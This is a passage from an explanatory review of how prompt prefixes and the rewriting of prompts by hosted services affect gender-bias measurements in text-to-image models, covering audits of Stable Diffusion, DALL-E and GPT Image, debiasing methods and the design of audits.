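| "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]" | 44.7% | 14 | 10.24 | 1.11 |
| "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]" | 29.2% | 16 | 17.57 | 8.72 |
| "A photo of a/an [occupation] smiling" | 44.7% | 16 | 10.77 | 3.06 |
| "A photo of a/an [occupation] at work" | 46.4% | 20 | 11.68 | 4.05 |

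With all captions included, the average amplification was 12.57 points, so the model seemed to exaggerate the imbalances in its training data considerably. The first two prompts differ only in their prefix, but the portrait prompt produced over seven more points of amplification. The last two differ only in their suffix, and their results were within a point of each other.

Results for a single occupation can vary much more. Women made up 29.2% of the attorneys in the training images, and the four prompts gave these results:

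| Prompt | Female share | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of the face of an attorney" | 42.8% | −13.6 |
| "A portrait photo of an attorney" | 9.4% | +19.8 |
| "A photo of an attorney smiling" | 43.1% | −13.9 |
| "A photo of an attorney at work" | 65.1% | dropped |

An auditor who used only the portrait prompt would conclude that Stable Diffusion strongly amplifies the bias against female attorneys, while one who used only the face prompt would conclude that it reduces the bias.

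### Matching the captions to the prompts

Seshadri and colleagues suspected that differences between captions and prompts caused much of the amplification. Their prompts never mention gender, but 59.5% of the captions do, through a pronoun, a name or a word such as "woman". People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

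They therefore first removed captions that indicate gender. For example, of every 100 mechanics in the training images, about 18 are women and 82 are men. Removing the captions that indicate gender leaves about 6 women and 58 men, so the female share falls from 17.6% to about 9%. The face prompt produced 1.6% women, so amplification for mechanics drops from 16 points to about 7 without any change to the generated images.

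The second correction is for other differences in wording. A search for "president" finds captions about the presidents of companies and basketball teams, while the model mostly draws heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues used a separate language model to encode the captions and prompts as vectors, then kept the 500 captions closest to each prompt. For "teacher", these included "Portrait of a smiling teacher in a classroom".

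Removing captions that indicate gender reduced average amplification from 12.57 to 8.66 points, choosing the closest captions reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. (The four figures in the table average 4.24, so the paper may contain a small error.) The remaining amplification was statistically distinguishable from zero for the portrait and "at work" prompts, but not for the other two.

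They also tried the reverse, using the original training captions as prompts and generating ten images from each. Amplification was then only 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because some captions gave a gender, and for those the generated gender matched the training image 98.4% of the time. The captions that did not mention gender are a better test, and they showed amplification of 2.05 points. This is still small, which is good evidence that most of the apparent amplification came from the wording.

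### Dropped occupations and the lean towards men

The rule for dropping occupations makes the four averages harder to compare, because each one covers a different set of jobs. It also excludes some of the largest effects of wording. Surgeons, for example, were 30.2% female in the training images, 82.5% with the face prompt and 15.6% with the portrait prompt. They count towards the portrait average but not the face average, although the face prompt produced the bigger change.

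Only 37 occupations remained in the analysis for all four prompts. Over those 37, uncorrected amplification was 13.1 points for the face prompt, 17.3 for the portrait prompt, 13.0 with "smiling" and 11.6 with "at work". Restricting the comparison to them shrinks the gap between the face and portrait prompts from 7.3 points to 4.2, so over 40% of the original gap came from averaging over different occupations. The corrections may have a similar problem, since changing the captions changes $T$ and can move an occupation across the 50% threshold.

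The amplification score also can't detect a general shift towards men, because such a shift raises the score for mostly male jobs and lowers it for mostly female ones. Therapists were 74.8% female in the training images and 63.3% female in the images generated with the portrait prompt, which counts as an 11.5-point reduction in bias.

Averaged over all 62 occupations, women made up 45.1% of the people in the training images. Three of the prompts came within two points of that figure, but the portrait prompt gave 29.2%. The portrait prompt produced a lower female share than the face prompt in 53 of the 62 occupations, and in 55 of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The filters could account for some of this difference if women in the portrait pictures were less likely to pass them, but they would have to remove women far more often than men to explain all of it.

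This may also be why the portrait prompt kept 8.72 points of amplification after both corrections. Choosing the closest captions should favour those that contain "portrait", so if those training images lean towards men, the correction should account for some of the shift. The rest could come from imperfect matching or guidance. The paper did not vary the guidance scale, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

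The pictures could still do harm even if the imbalance were fully explained. Someone who types "mechanic" without a gender gets almost no women, whatever the training captions said. Seshadri and colleagues similarly distinguish whether the model reflects its training data, which they measured, from whether its pictures reflect the world. Their result matters mainly to developers. If the captions cause much of the imbalance, the paper suggests that rewriting them to resemble real prompts might reduce it.

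### Later work on training data

In later work, Roos and colleagues accept that captions and prompts differ too much for a simple comparison. They decided that repeating the matching procedure would be too complex, so their experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1 have no training baseline and measure only how the results changed with the settings.

One study used the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" throughout and varied the number of denoising steps from 6 to 250. The male share ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, generally rising with the number of steps. At the highest male share, the odds of a woman were about a quarter of their value at the lowest. The prefix "A photo of the face of" gave 26.5% female lawyers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, against 8% with the portrait prefix. Starting from 26.5%, the same proportional change in the odds would lower the female share by about 18 points, rather than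 about four.

The LAION-400M study by Girrbach and colleagues predicted over 60% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's gender balance from caption data. A good straight-line fit is compatible with any amount of amplification, so this result isn't evidence against it. If a model doubled every imbalance in its training data, the fit would be perfect. A prefix that lowered the female share by ten points for every category would also leave the fit unchanged. The study used one template throughout and kept captions that indicate gender, so the results can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from the wording.

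### One model against another

When two models respond differently to a prefix, changing it can reverse their ranking. In this invented example, the figures are the female share for the same set of occupations:

| | "a photo of" | "a portrait of" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 25% |
| Model B | 32% | 30% |

Model A is closer to an even split with "a photo of", and model B is closer with "a portrait of". Now suppose that one audit tests A with "a portrait of" and reports 25%, while another tests B with "a photo of" and reports 32%. The seven-point gap can be broken down in two ways:

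$$25 - 32 = \underbrace{(25 - 30)}_{\text{models, portrait}} + \underbrace{(30 - 32)}_{\text{prefixes, model B}}$$

$$25 - 32 = \underbrace{(40 - 32)}_{\text{models, photo}} + \underbrace{(25 - 40)}_{\text{prefixes, model A}}$$

In the first, model A's share of women is five points lower than model B's, and in the second it is eight points higher. A reader with only the two published figures cannot tell which model shows more women when both use the same prefix. Even knowing the prefix's effect on one model would give only one of the two answers.

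The choice of prefix can reverse which of two models shows more women. In the portraits that Vandewiele and colleagues generated, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large showed fewer women than SDXL with "corporate" (4% against 16%) but more with "beautiful" (47% against 34%). Only the adjective in the prefix changed, and both gaps are too large to be due to chance. Changing the noun can also shift the gender balance. GPT Image 1.5 showed mostly men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone".

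Seshadri and colleagues' results show a milder reversal. By their uncorrected measure, Stable Diffusion 1.5 amplified bias slightly more than 1.4 with the face prefix (10.87 versus 10.24 points) and slightly less with the portrait prefix (16.36 versus 17.57). Those gaps are small enough to be chance, but the gaps in the share of mechanics drawn as women are larger. Version 1.5 produced more female mechanics than 1.4 with "A photo of the face of a mechanic" (6.4% versus 1.6%) and fewer with "A photo of a mechanic at work" (20.8% versus 35.3%), though these prompts differ in suffix as well as prefix.

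#### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Published figures for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are hard to compare because the audits used different prefixes. Naik and Nushi used "a portrait of" only for DALL-E 2, so the prefix varies along with the model in their own comparison, while Luccioni and colleagues used "Photo portrait of" for both models. If "portrait" lowers the female share by close to 15 points, as it did in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it could hide or create a sizeable difference between models. The audits also used different occupations and ways of labelling gender.

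*Generated Bias* (2024) compares Stable Diffusion v2 and DALL-E 2 in one study and rates Stable Diffusion v2 as more biased in most categories. This ranks the models more reliably than comparing figures from separate audits, but the ranking may not hold for prompts worded differently.

An auditor could rank Midjourney as producing either the highest or the lowest share of men among three models, depending on which figure from *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* they used. Midjourney's share was 82.1% for prompts that name the occupation and 65.7% for prompts that describe the role. Gupta and Brown found 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

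#### A newer model with fewer templates

Gupta and Brown also compared the Stable Diffusion family with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations. The Stable Diffusion pictures showed 84.5% men and the GPT-image-1 pictures 68.5%. They used all five of their templates for Stable Diffusion but only "a photo of a {occupation}" for GPT-image-1, so the difference could come partly from the wording.

The choice of occupations also favoured GPT-image-1. Gupta and Brown picked the five most stereotyped occupations after seeing the Stable Diffusion results, so almost any other model would tend to look more balanced on them. The reported figures also contain a small error, since 68.5% of 100 pictures is not a whole number. Gupta and Brown describe the comparison as preliminary. They could remove the difference in wording by using only the 400 Stable Diffusion pictures for these occupations that came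 from the first template, but the occupations would still favour GPT-image-1.

#### When the measure changes the ranking

Even when models are tested with the same templates, their ranking can depend on the measure. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium looks less biased than version 1.5 by overall male share (70.1% against 77.0%), but slightly more biased by average distance from an even split (29.1 points against 28.9). This can happen if a model shows more women overall but adds them mostly in jobs where most of the people shown were already women.

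Different measures can also make two audits seem to disagree. Gupta and Brown's male shares put SDXL 11 points above Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while Lyu and colleagues give the two models nearly equal bias scores, 0.752 and 0.730. Lyu and colleagues' score is based on distance from an even split, and their results correspond to distances of 37.6 and 36.5 points. On that scale, Gupta and Brown's figures are 32.5 and 29.1. SDXL is therefore somewhat more biased in both audits, and the gaps between the models differ by only about two points. Prompt wording could explain that difference, as could the choice of subjects, since many of Lyu and colleagues' prompts are not about occupations.

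Averaging over many prompts can make rankings more reliable, but only if the effects of wording cancel out. They did for the five nouns for a person that Girrbach and colleagues tested, but the effect of the portrait prefix in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment remained even after averaging over 62 occupations.

### A model before and after debiasing

Debiasing methods are meant to make a model show different groups more equally. A method can work well on the prompt template its developers used and less well on others, but the few published tests of this usually change more than the prefix.

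*LightFair* retrains the text encoder so that an encoded prompt is about equally close to pictures of each gender. Its main template is "Photo portrait of a/an {occupation}, a person". Kim and colleagues use almost the same template, but they assign a gender to each seed in advance, then repeatedly adjust the encoded prompt during generation until CLIP detects that gender in the unfinished picture. Both papers use the Bias-O score, where 0 means that the genders appear equally often.

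| Method and model | Test prompt | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightFair, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | main template | 0.73 | 0.30 | 59% |
| | 30 prompts from real captions | 0.61 | 0.48 | 21% |
| | "Photo portrait of two {occupation}, two people" | 0.35 | 0.13 | 63% |
| | the same with three people | 0.46 | 0.30 | 35% |
| LightFair, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | main template | 0.85 | 0.33 | 61% |
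| | two people | 0.65 | 0.54 | 17% |
| | three people | 0.70 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | main template | 0.85 | 0.26 | 69% |
| | "a photo of a {profession}" | uncertain | 0.19 | uncertain |

The results in *LightFair* do not support its claim that the method is "equally effective across diverse prompts". On real captions, the reduction was about a third as large as on the main template, and on Stable Diffusion 2.1 the method had little effect on pictures of two or three people. The paper gives a spread of about 0.25 around each real-caption score, so the exact reduction is uncertain. None of these tests isolates the effect of the prefix, because the group prompts keep "Photo portrait of" and change the number of people, while the real captions change nearly everything.

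Kim and colleagues came closer with a second template, which changes "Photo portrait of" to "a photo of" and removes the final ", a person". The score after debiasing was 0.19, slightly better than on the main template, so the method seems to produce fairly balanced pictures with the new wording. This is plausible because the method responds to the picture as it forms, so it should depend less on the prompt.

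The size of the improvement is much less certain. Kim and colleagues give a score of 0.73 before debiasing for the new template on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but that row of results, including the quality scores, is identical to the row for the *main* template on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The same is true of the results for race. Someone may have copied the wrong rows. If so, the before and after figures differ in model version and template as well as in debiasing, and the true improvement could be larger or smaller than reported.

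This also makes it hard to judge how debiasing affected image quality. After debiasing, the FID score (lower is better) was 226 with the main template and 304 with the new one. Kim and colleagues calculated FID by comparing the pictures with 10,000 face photographs from FairFace. "A photo of" probably gives wider shots than "Photo portrait of", and wider shots would look less like FairFace's close-ups even if debiasing did no damage. Running the undebiased model on the new template would answer both questions.

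#### Comparing methods from different papers

Other recent papers test their methods on different wordings. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) uses "a photo of a/an [occupation]" with 34 occupations. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses "a photo of a person who works as a/an [profession]". *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses "the face of a nurse" and similar prompts for firefighters and CEOs, which don't specify a medium such as a photo.

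Readers can't tell from these papers' scores which method is best, partly because the starting imbalance depends on the prefix. Suppose two methods work equally well, each halving the gap between the shares of men and women. One team uses a prefix that produces 90% men, and its method lowers that share to 70%. The other uses a prefix that produces 70% men, and its method lowers that share to 60%. The first method seems twice as effective because the share of men falls by 20 percentage points rather than 10, while the second seems to leave a fairer model because the final split is closer to even.

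Some tests of mitigations change the subject of the prompt but keep the same prefix. The method in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) learns its groups of pictures from "a photo of a person", then reduces gender imbalance on prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". This is evidence that the method transfers to new occupations, but these prompts don't test whether it transfers to other prefixes.

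*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* has a broader design, with five templates and 30 occupations separate from the ten used to calculate its adjustments. Each adjustment is the difference between the encodings of two prompts, such as "a photo of a {demographic} {profession}" and "a photo of a {profession}". Since both prompts have the same prefix, most of its direct contribution should cancel out. But the prefix also changes the encoding of later words, so an adjustment calculated with "a photo of" may not work as well with "a portrait of".

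Testing a few extra templates may still miss the prompts on which a method fails. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) searches automatically for prompts that produce mostly one gender without mentioning gender. In some of its examples, added details such as the colour pink or reading shift the images towards women. A debiased model could show equal numbers of men and women for "a photo of a doctor" and still show mostly women when the prompt mentions something pink.

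## When the service rewrites the prompt

An auditor who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer knows exactly what text the model receives. But many people use image generators through a hosted service such as ChatGPT, where a language model may rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. An auditor who types "a photo of a nurse" and "a portrait of a nurse" into such a service may be comparing two longer prompts that the language model wrote.

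### From the typed prompt to the picture

The service combines the user's prompt with its own standing instructions, the system prompt. A language model then writes a new prompt that follows those instructions, and the image model generates the picture from the new prompt. The auditor's prefix can affect the picture only if the language model keeps it in the new prompt or chooses other words differently because of it.

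OpenAI's *Image generation*, a 2026 developer guide to its image tool, includes the example prompt "Generate an image of gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt begins "A gray tabby cat hugging an otter", puts the scarf on the otter, adds a "warm, heartwarming style" and drops the words "an image of". Those words describe little of the picture, so losing them may not matter, but a rewriter could drop or replace "a photo of" in the same way.

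Some open models use a system prompt without writing any new text. SANA and Qwen-Image, which encode prompts with a language model, put a fixed instruction in front of the user's words. Because these encoders process text from left to right, the instruction can influence how every word after it is encoded, including the prefix.

### DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

OpenAI's July 2022 change to DALL-E 2 applied "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender. "A photo of" and "a portrait of" specify neither, so the change presumably covered both. In its internal evaluation, OpenAI found that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether this was a rise from, say, 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

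OpenAI did not explain the technique, but users soon suspected that the service was adding words to their prompts. Some tested this by asking for a person holding a sign and ending the prompt at "that says". They reported signs with words such as "black" and "female", which suggests that the service had added those words to the end of the prompt. These examples are good evidence that it sometimes added words, but they don't show how often.

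The change also makes it harder to compare DALL-E 2 results over time. OpenAI's images of all-male builders and all-female flight attendants date from April 2022, before the change, while the audits published in 2023 may reflect it.

OpenAI publicly documented the rewriting for DALL-E 3. ChatGPT wrote the prompts for the image model and filled in details when a request was vague. In an early trial, the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe a wider range of people.

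OpenAI illustrated this change with two rows of pictures for the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian", one from the system before the change and one from the system after it. ChatGPT expanded the prompt in both cases, so the test compares two sets of instructions, not rewritten prompts with unrewritten ones. OpenAI published no counts for the test and did not repeat it with "a photo of".

A second test scored how well different set-ups followed OpenAI's guidelines for describing people. The scores are useful only for comparing the set-ups.

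| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Changed | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Changing the instructions alone added 3.2 points, while a second rewrite added at least 10. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, partly because it was faster. Audits of DALL-E 3 at launch therefore tested both the image model and OpenAI's compromise between speed and diversity.

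Rewriting could also change what the user had specified. One expanded prompt added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a scene of tiny potato kings. In another example, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man. A word that a service adds to diversify people could therefore also change the setting and the kind of picture.

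Developers who used DALL-E 3 through an API, an interface for programs, had little control over the rewriting. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user added "Do not revise my prompt", but the service revised it anyway. A user in the same thread tried two suggested workarounds, one of which kept the prompt intact. With the other, the service kept the medium but rewrote "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees" as a long description beginning "An acrylic painting showcasing a vibrant sunflower".

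Microsoft also offered DALL-E 3 through its Azure service. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, developers can't switch the rewriting off, and the same prompt can produce different rewrites. This affects audits such as Saeed and colleagues', which used several templates on DALL-E 3 to check that an effect held across different wordings. If the service rewrote the templates, the wordings that reached the image model may have been more or less alike than the originals.

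### Current services

In March 2025, OpenAI moved image generation into its language model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the feature as embedded "deep in the architecture". Such a model does not need to send a written prompt to a separate image generator, but OpenAI's later developer tools still include a step that rewrites the prompt.

Developers can use the newer GPT Image models through two APIs. In the Responses API, which is designed for conversations, a language model automatically revises the prompt and the service returns the revised text. In the Image API, developers select an image model directly and send it a prompt, according to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a more general guide from later in 2026. The Image API is better for testing a prefix, but the prompt may still be changed, since OpenAI's reference page, *Images*, lists an optional field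 for a revised prompt for this API too.

ChatGPT also has a thinking mode that reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before producing the picture, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The same prefix could then give different results on different days because the search results had changed. OpenAI declined to say what kind of model Images 2.0 is (The Next Web, *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*), so outsiders can't easily tell which part of the system caused a difference.

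These systems also change quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, had updated its guide to version 2.5 by September, and announced version 2.6 on November 4 in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

Google's 2025 documentation for Imagen, one of its image generators, described a prompt rewriter that developers could switch off. An auditor could therefore test the effect of rewriting by running the same prefixes with and without it.

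### System prompts and bias

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested whether language models make image generators more biased. They compared SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image with four models that use the older CLIP and T5 encoders: two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two of FLUX.1. They wrote 256 prompts at each of four levels:

- an occupation alone, such as "A CEO"
- an occupation with a demographic word, such as "An Asian CEO"
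- the same with an activity, such as listening to music
- a long description that a language model wrote from the occupation alone

They made ten pictures per prompt with each model, 10,240 per model, and had another AI model label gender, age, ethnicity and body type. They didn't score any attribute that the prompt specified. For the rest, they calculated

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{p}-\mathbf{u}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{1-1/N}}$$

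where $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of shares for the groups, $\mathbf{u}$ is an even split and $N$ is the number of groups. They averaged this over prompts. The score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a single group. With two genders it equals Lyu and colleagues' score, which small samples inflate: with ten pictures per prompt, an unbiased model would average about 0.25.

Park and colleagues conclude that the models with language-model encoders are markedly more biased, but the gap is fairly small. When they repeated the labelling with a second AI model, the four older-style models scored between 0.806 and 0.842, against 0.862 for SANA and 0.867 for Qwen-Image. With GPT-4o as the labeller, one FLUX.1 model scored 0.886, above SANA's 0.859. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't show that the encoder caused the gap.

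They name system prompts as a primary cause of the bias. They tested this by removing the default system prompt, and by replacing it using their method, FairPro, which has the model's own language model identify possible stereotypes and write a new instruction for each prompt.

| Model | System prompt | Gender bias | Average bias, four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | default | 0.906 | 0.876 |
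| | none | 0.916 | 0.867 |
| | FairPro | 0.771 | 0.790 |
| Qwen-Image | default | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| | none | 0.917 | 0.890 |
| | FairPro | 0.816 | 0.844 |

Removing the system prompt hardly changed the pictures, and SANA's gender score even rose slightly. This is strong evidence that the default instruction is not the main source of the bias. But a different instruction can make a real difference. With FairPro, SANA's gender score fell from 0.906 to 0.771, so the more common gender's average share fell from about 95% to 89%. A service could therefore change who appears in its pictures by changing the instruction, even if the image model and the auditor's prefix stay the same.

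Removing the system prompt had a larger effect on the language model than on the pictures. Park and colleagues measured which of two sentences the language model preferred, such as "He is a {occupation}" or "She is a {occupation}". Without the system prompt, 27% of the occupations that had leaned male became neutral, as did 36% of those that had leaned female. Since the pictures barely changed, this preference is a poor predictor of what the image generator will draw.

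### How gender gets into the text

Park and colleagues' rewritten prompts show how a language model can specify a person's gender before the image is generated. "A home health aide" became "a professional woman in her late 40s", and the prompt for "a cab driver" gained the phrase "his weathered face". The prompt for an accountant contained no gendered noun or pronoun, but it mentioned a "tasteful tie", which would probably make the image model draw a man. An auditor who searched the text only for words like "man" and "she" would miss this cue.

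The rewriter also specified the kind of picture. It put the credit analyst in a "medium shot", described the cab driver's picture as a "documentary-style photograph" and made the actor's suitable for a headshot. The original prompts had no prefix, so the medium and framing, which an auditor would normally control, came from the rewriter.

Rewriting helps pictures match their prompts more closely, but Park and colleagues also conclude that it increases bias. In their main results, Qwen-Image's bias score rose from 0.859 for prompts that named only an occupation to 0.940 for rewritten prompts, while SANA's fell slightly, from 0.857 to 0.848. With the second labeller, the score rose for all six models.

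Part of the increase may come from the design of the test, because Park and colleagues used one rewritten prompt for all ten pictures of each occupation. If a rewriter described nurses as women half the time and as men half the time, any single rewrite would still give ten pictures of the same gender and a bias score of 1. With a new rewrite for each picture, the results would be close to even. Services normally rewrite each request separately, so this test could overstate the bias users see.

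The decoded text is weaker evidence. Park and colleagues had SANA's language model write a description for each prompt, then compared the gender words in it with the gender shown in the pictures. For bare occupations, the text and pictures agreed 64% of the time. They would agree 62.5% of the time by chance if both leaned male for three-quarters of occupations and female for the rest. SANA's image generator also never receives this text, so the text is only an indirect sign of what the encoder passes on.

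### What rewriting does to a prefix test

For a service that rewrites prompts, the female share is

$$P(\text{female}\mid\text{typed prompt}) = \sum_r P(r\mid\text{typed prompt})\,P(\text{female}\mid r)$$

where $r$ runs over the possible rewrites. The typed prefix affects the first factor, and the image model determines the second. If a rewrite specifies a woman, the second factor is close to 1 whatever the prefix was.

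Rewriting can hide a prefix effect or create one, as in two hypothetical services. Service A's image model responds to the prefix, but its rewriter specifies a gender in 80% of prompts, split evenly between women and men, and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Service B's image model draws the same share of women with either prefix, but its rewriter always specifies a gender and adds "woman" less often when the prefix asks for a portrait.

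| Invented service | Female share, "a photo of" | Female share, "a portrait of" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, image model alone | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| A, with rewriting | 49% | 46% | 3 points |
| B, image model alone | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| B, with rewriting | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

An auditor who tested only the finished services would conclude that the prefix affects B's image model much more than A's, when it actually affects A's more.

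Rewriting can also reduce the effective sample size. If an auditor gets 100 pictures from 25 rewrites, and each rewrite specifies a gender, the pictures contain only 25 independent choices of gender. For an even split, the standard error is 10 percentage points rather than 5. Making a separate request for each picture avoids the problem.

### Auditing a model or a service

A model audit measures what an image model produces from a known text, while a service audit measures what users get when they type a prompt, including the effects of any rewriting and filtering. Both can be correct and still disagree. For example, an image model might produce mostly men from prompts that don't specify gender, while its service shows an even split because the rewriter adds "woman" to half of them. The service result is more relevant to what the public sees, but a developer who plans to use the model without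 that rewriter would find the model result more useful.

| Route | What reaches the image model | What an auditor can save |
|---|---|---|
| Open model on the auditor's computer | the typed prompt and any system prompt in the software | all of the text and settings |
| DALL-E 3 on Azure | a rewritten prompt | the typed and rewritten prompts |
| GPT Image, Responses API | a revised prompt | the typed and revised prompts |
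| GPT Image, Image API | the developer's prompt, possibly revised | the typed prompt and any revised one returned |
| ChatGPT | a request that ChatGPT may have expanded or researched | the typed prompt, the mode and any prompt shown |

Where a service returns the revised prompt, the auditor can compare the texts before looking at any pictures. If the share of revised prompts that specify a woman differs between "a photo of" and "a portrait of", at least part of the effect comes from the rewriter. The auditor can then send the original prompts through the Image API. A gap that appears through the Responses API but not through the Image API probably comes from rewriting. To check this, the auditor can also send the saved revised prompts through the Image API, which should reproduce the gap if rewriting caused it.

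OpenAI warned in 2023 that DALL-E 3 could give different results through ChatGPT and the API because their safety measures differed. An auditor who wants to describe what ChatGPT users see therefore has to test ChatGPT rather than the API, preferably in a new conversation for each prompt so that earlier requests don't influence later ones.

Services can also change their instructions without changing the model's name. An auditor should therefore record the date of every run and alternate the prefixes, rather than finish all the photos before starting the portraits. A change partway through will then affect both prefixes about equally. The published result should also name the model, the access route and the date, for example "GPT Image 2.6 Flare through the Image API, November 10, 2026", because a percentage labelled only "ChatGPT" or "GPT Image" could describe several different systems.

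## How to control the prefix in an audit

An auditor should decide what the audit has to find out before choosing a prefix. To learn whether an update changed who appears in a model's pictures, they need the same wording before and after the update. To describe what the public gets, they need wording that resembles the public's. To learn whether any innocent prompt gives a badly skewed result, they have to try many unusual prompts.

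| Question | Prompts to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did a change to the model alter who appears? | one fixed template | the answer may hold only for that template |
| How does the model behave across ordinary wordings? | a balanced set of templates | the auditor decides what counts as ordinary |
| What do users get? | prompts sampled from users' logs | logs cover few platforms and go out of date |
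| Can a neutral prompt give a badly skewed result? | prompts found by automated search | the search doesn't measure how often this happens |

### One template or several

A fixed template makes comparisons simple. *Strike a POSE* (2026), a study of how image generators depict women and men, begins every prompt with "A realistic photograph of a man" or "A realistic photograph of a woman". The main prompts add "working as" and one of 20 occupations, and a reference prompt leaves this out. Any systematic difference between the two sets of pictures must come from the added words. Later audits can also reuse the template to repeat the test exactly.

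A result from one template may not apply to any other wording. The debiasing method in *LightFair*, for example, worked much less well on prompts from real captions than on its main template. If every audit used the same template, developers could also tune their models to it.

A balanced set of templates reduces this risk. *ContextBias* (2026) starts with "a photo of a [role]" and adds either a location or an activity and a location, using versions that suit the role and versions that don't. This gives five base prompts per role. Two paraphrases of each, plus three prompts with substituted activities or locations, bring the total to 18 prompts per role and 1,656 overall.

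An auditor who averages results over several prefixes has the difficulty of deciding what to balance. A set with "a photo of", "a photograph of", "a picture of" and "a painting of" has four prefixes, but three of them will mostly give photographs. The auditor could instead combine three media (photograph, painting, unspecified) with three framings (close-up, full-length, unspecified), which gives nine prefixes. The average can still mislead. If one prefix gives 70% women and another gives 30%, the average is an even split that neither prefix produces, so the auditor should also report each prefix separately.

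### Prompts from real users

To find out what users get, an auditor can sample prompts that people have typed. *DiffusionDB* (2022) is a public collection of 1.8 million different prompts for Stable Diffusion and 14 million of the resulting pictures. It includes the seed and settings, so an auditor can rerun a prompt much as the user did.

*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) counted the words in these prompts. "Portrait" appeared in 412,547 of about 2.2 million prompts, or 19%. "Photo" was among the 50 most common words across three collections but outside the top 20 in DiffusionDB, so it appeared in less than 13% of the prompts there. These figures count single words anywhere in a prompt. Nobody appears to have published a count of "photo of" or "portrait of" as opening words, although this would be easy to do with DiffusionDB.

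Users often name a kind of picture in their prompts. Dehouche and Dehouche (2023), in *What's in a Text-to-Image Prompt?*, found that the medium was one of the main elements of 72,980 Stable Diffusion prompts, along with the subject, lighting and artistic references. But typical audit prompts, such as the five-word "A photo of a nurse", are much shorter than users' prompts. The median DiffusionDB prompt had 26 terms, counting punctuation marks.

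An auditor who has counted the opening words of users' prompts could keep the occupations fixed and weight each prefix by its use. For example, if "a portrait of" gives 30% women and "a photo of" gives 45%, the average with equal weights is 37.5%. If users write "a portrait of" four times as often as "a photo of", the weighted average is 33%.

Logs also need careful sampling:

- A few users can dominate. The most common prompt in DiffusionDB appeared 1,010 times, all from one person. An auditor who wants to represent people rather than requests should limit the number of prompts per user.
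- Many prompts are repeats. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied almost six million prompts from CivitAI, a site for sharing modified versions of Stable Diffusion. They put repeats at 40–50% of submissions, though their monthly counts imply up to 57%. They also found that users increasingly relied on the site's popular tags, so these prompts may not represent users elsewhere.
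- Wording changes quickly. McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, compared Midjourney prompts from mid-2022 and late 2023. "Artstation", the name of an art site that users added to improve their pictures, fell from 4.7% of the descriptive phrases to below 1.2%. Average prompt length fell by a third.
- Public logs cover few services. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) analyzed 20,840 prompts from a commercial platform and found much more varied requests than benchmarks suggest.

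The auditor must also decide whether to keep prompts that specify gender. These prompts belong in the sample if the question is how many women appear in the pictures people make. If the question is whom the model draws by default, the auditor should leave them out, but the remaining prompts may then be unusual in other ways.

### Searching for the worst neutral prompt

An automated search looks for prompts that nobody thought to test. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, released in December 2025, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues have a language model write prompts one token at a time, with instructions to keep them gender-neutral. Small classifiers use the image model's internal values to estimate how likely the picture is to show the target gender. The program then keeps the partial prompts with the highest scores. When the target is men, the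 score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \log P(s) + \lambda \log \bar{P}(\text{male}\mid s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to prompt $s$, so this term favours natural text. $\bar{P}$ is the classifiers' average estimate over several sets of starting noise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gender estimate.

The team collected 100 prompts with each method, removed those that revealed gender, and generated ten images from each of the rest. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias.

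| Prompts | Male share, original | Male share, debiased | Female share, original | Female share, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, one per occupation | 53% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 27% | 36% |
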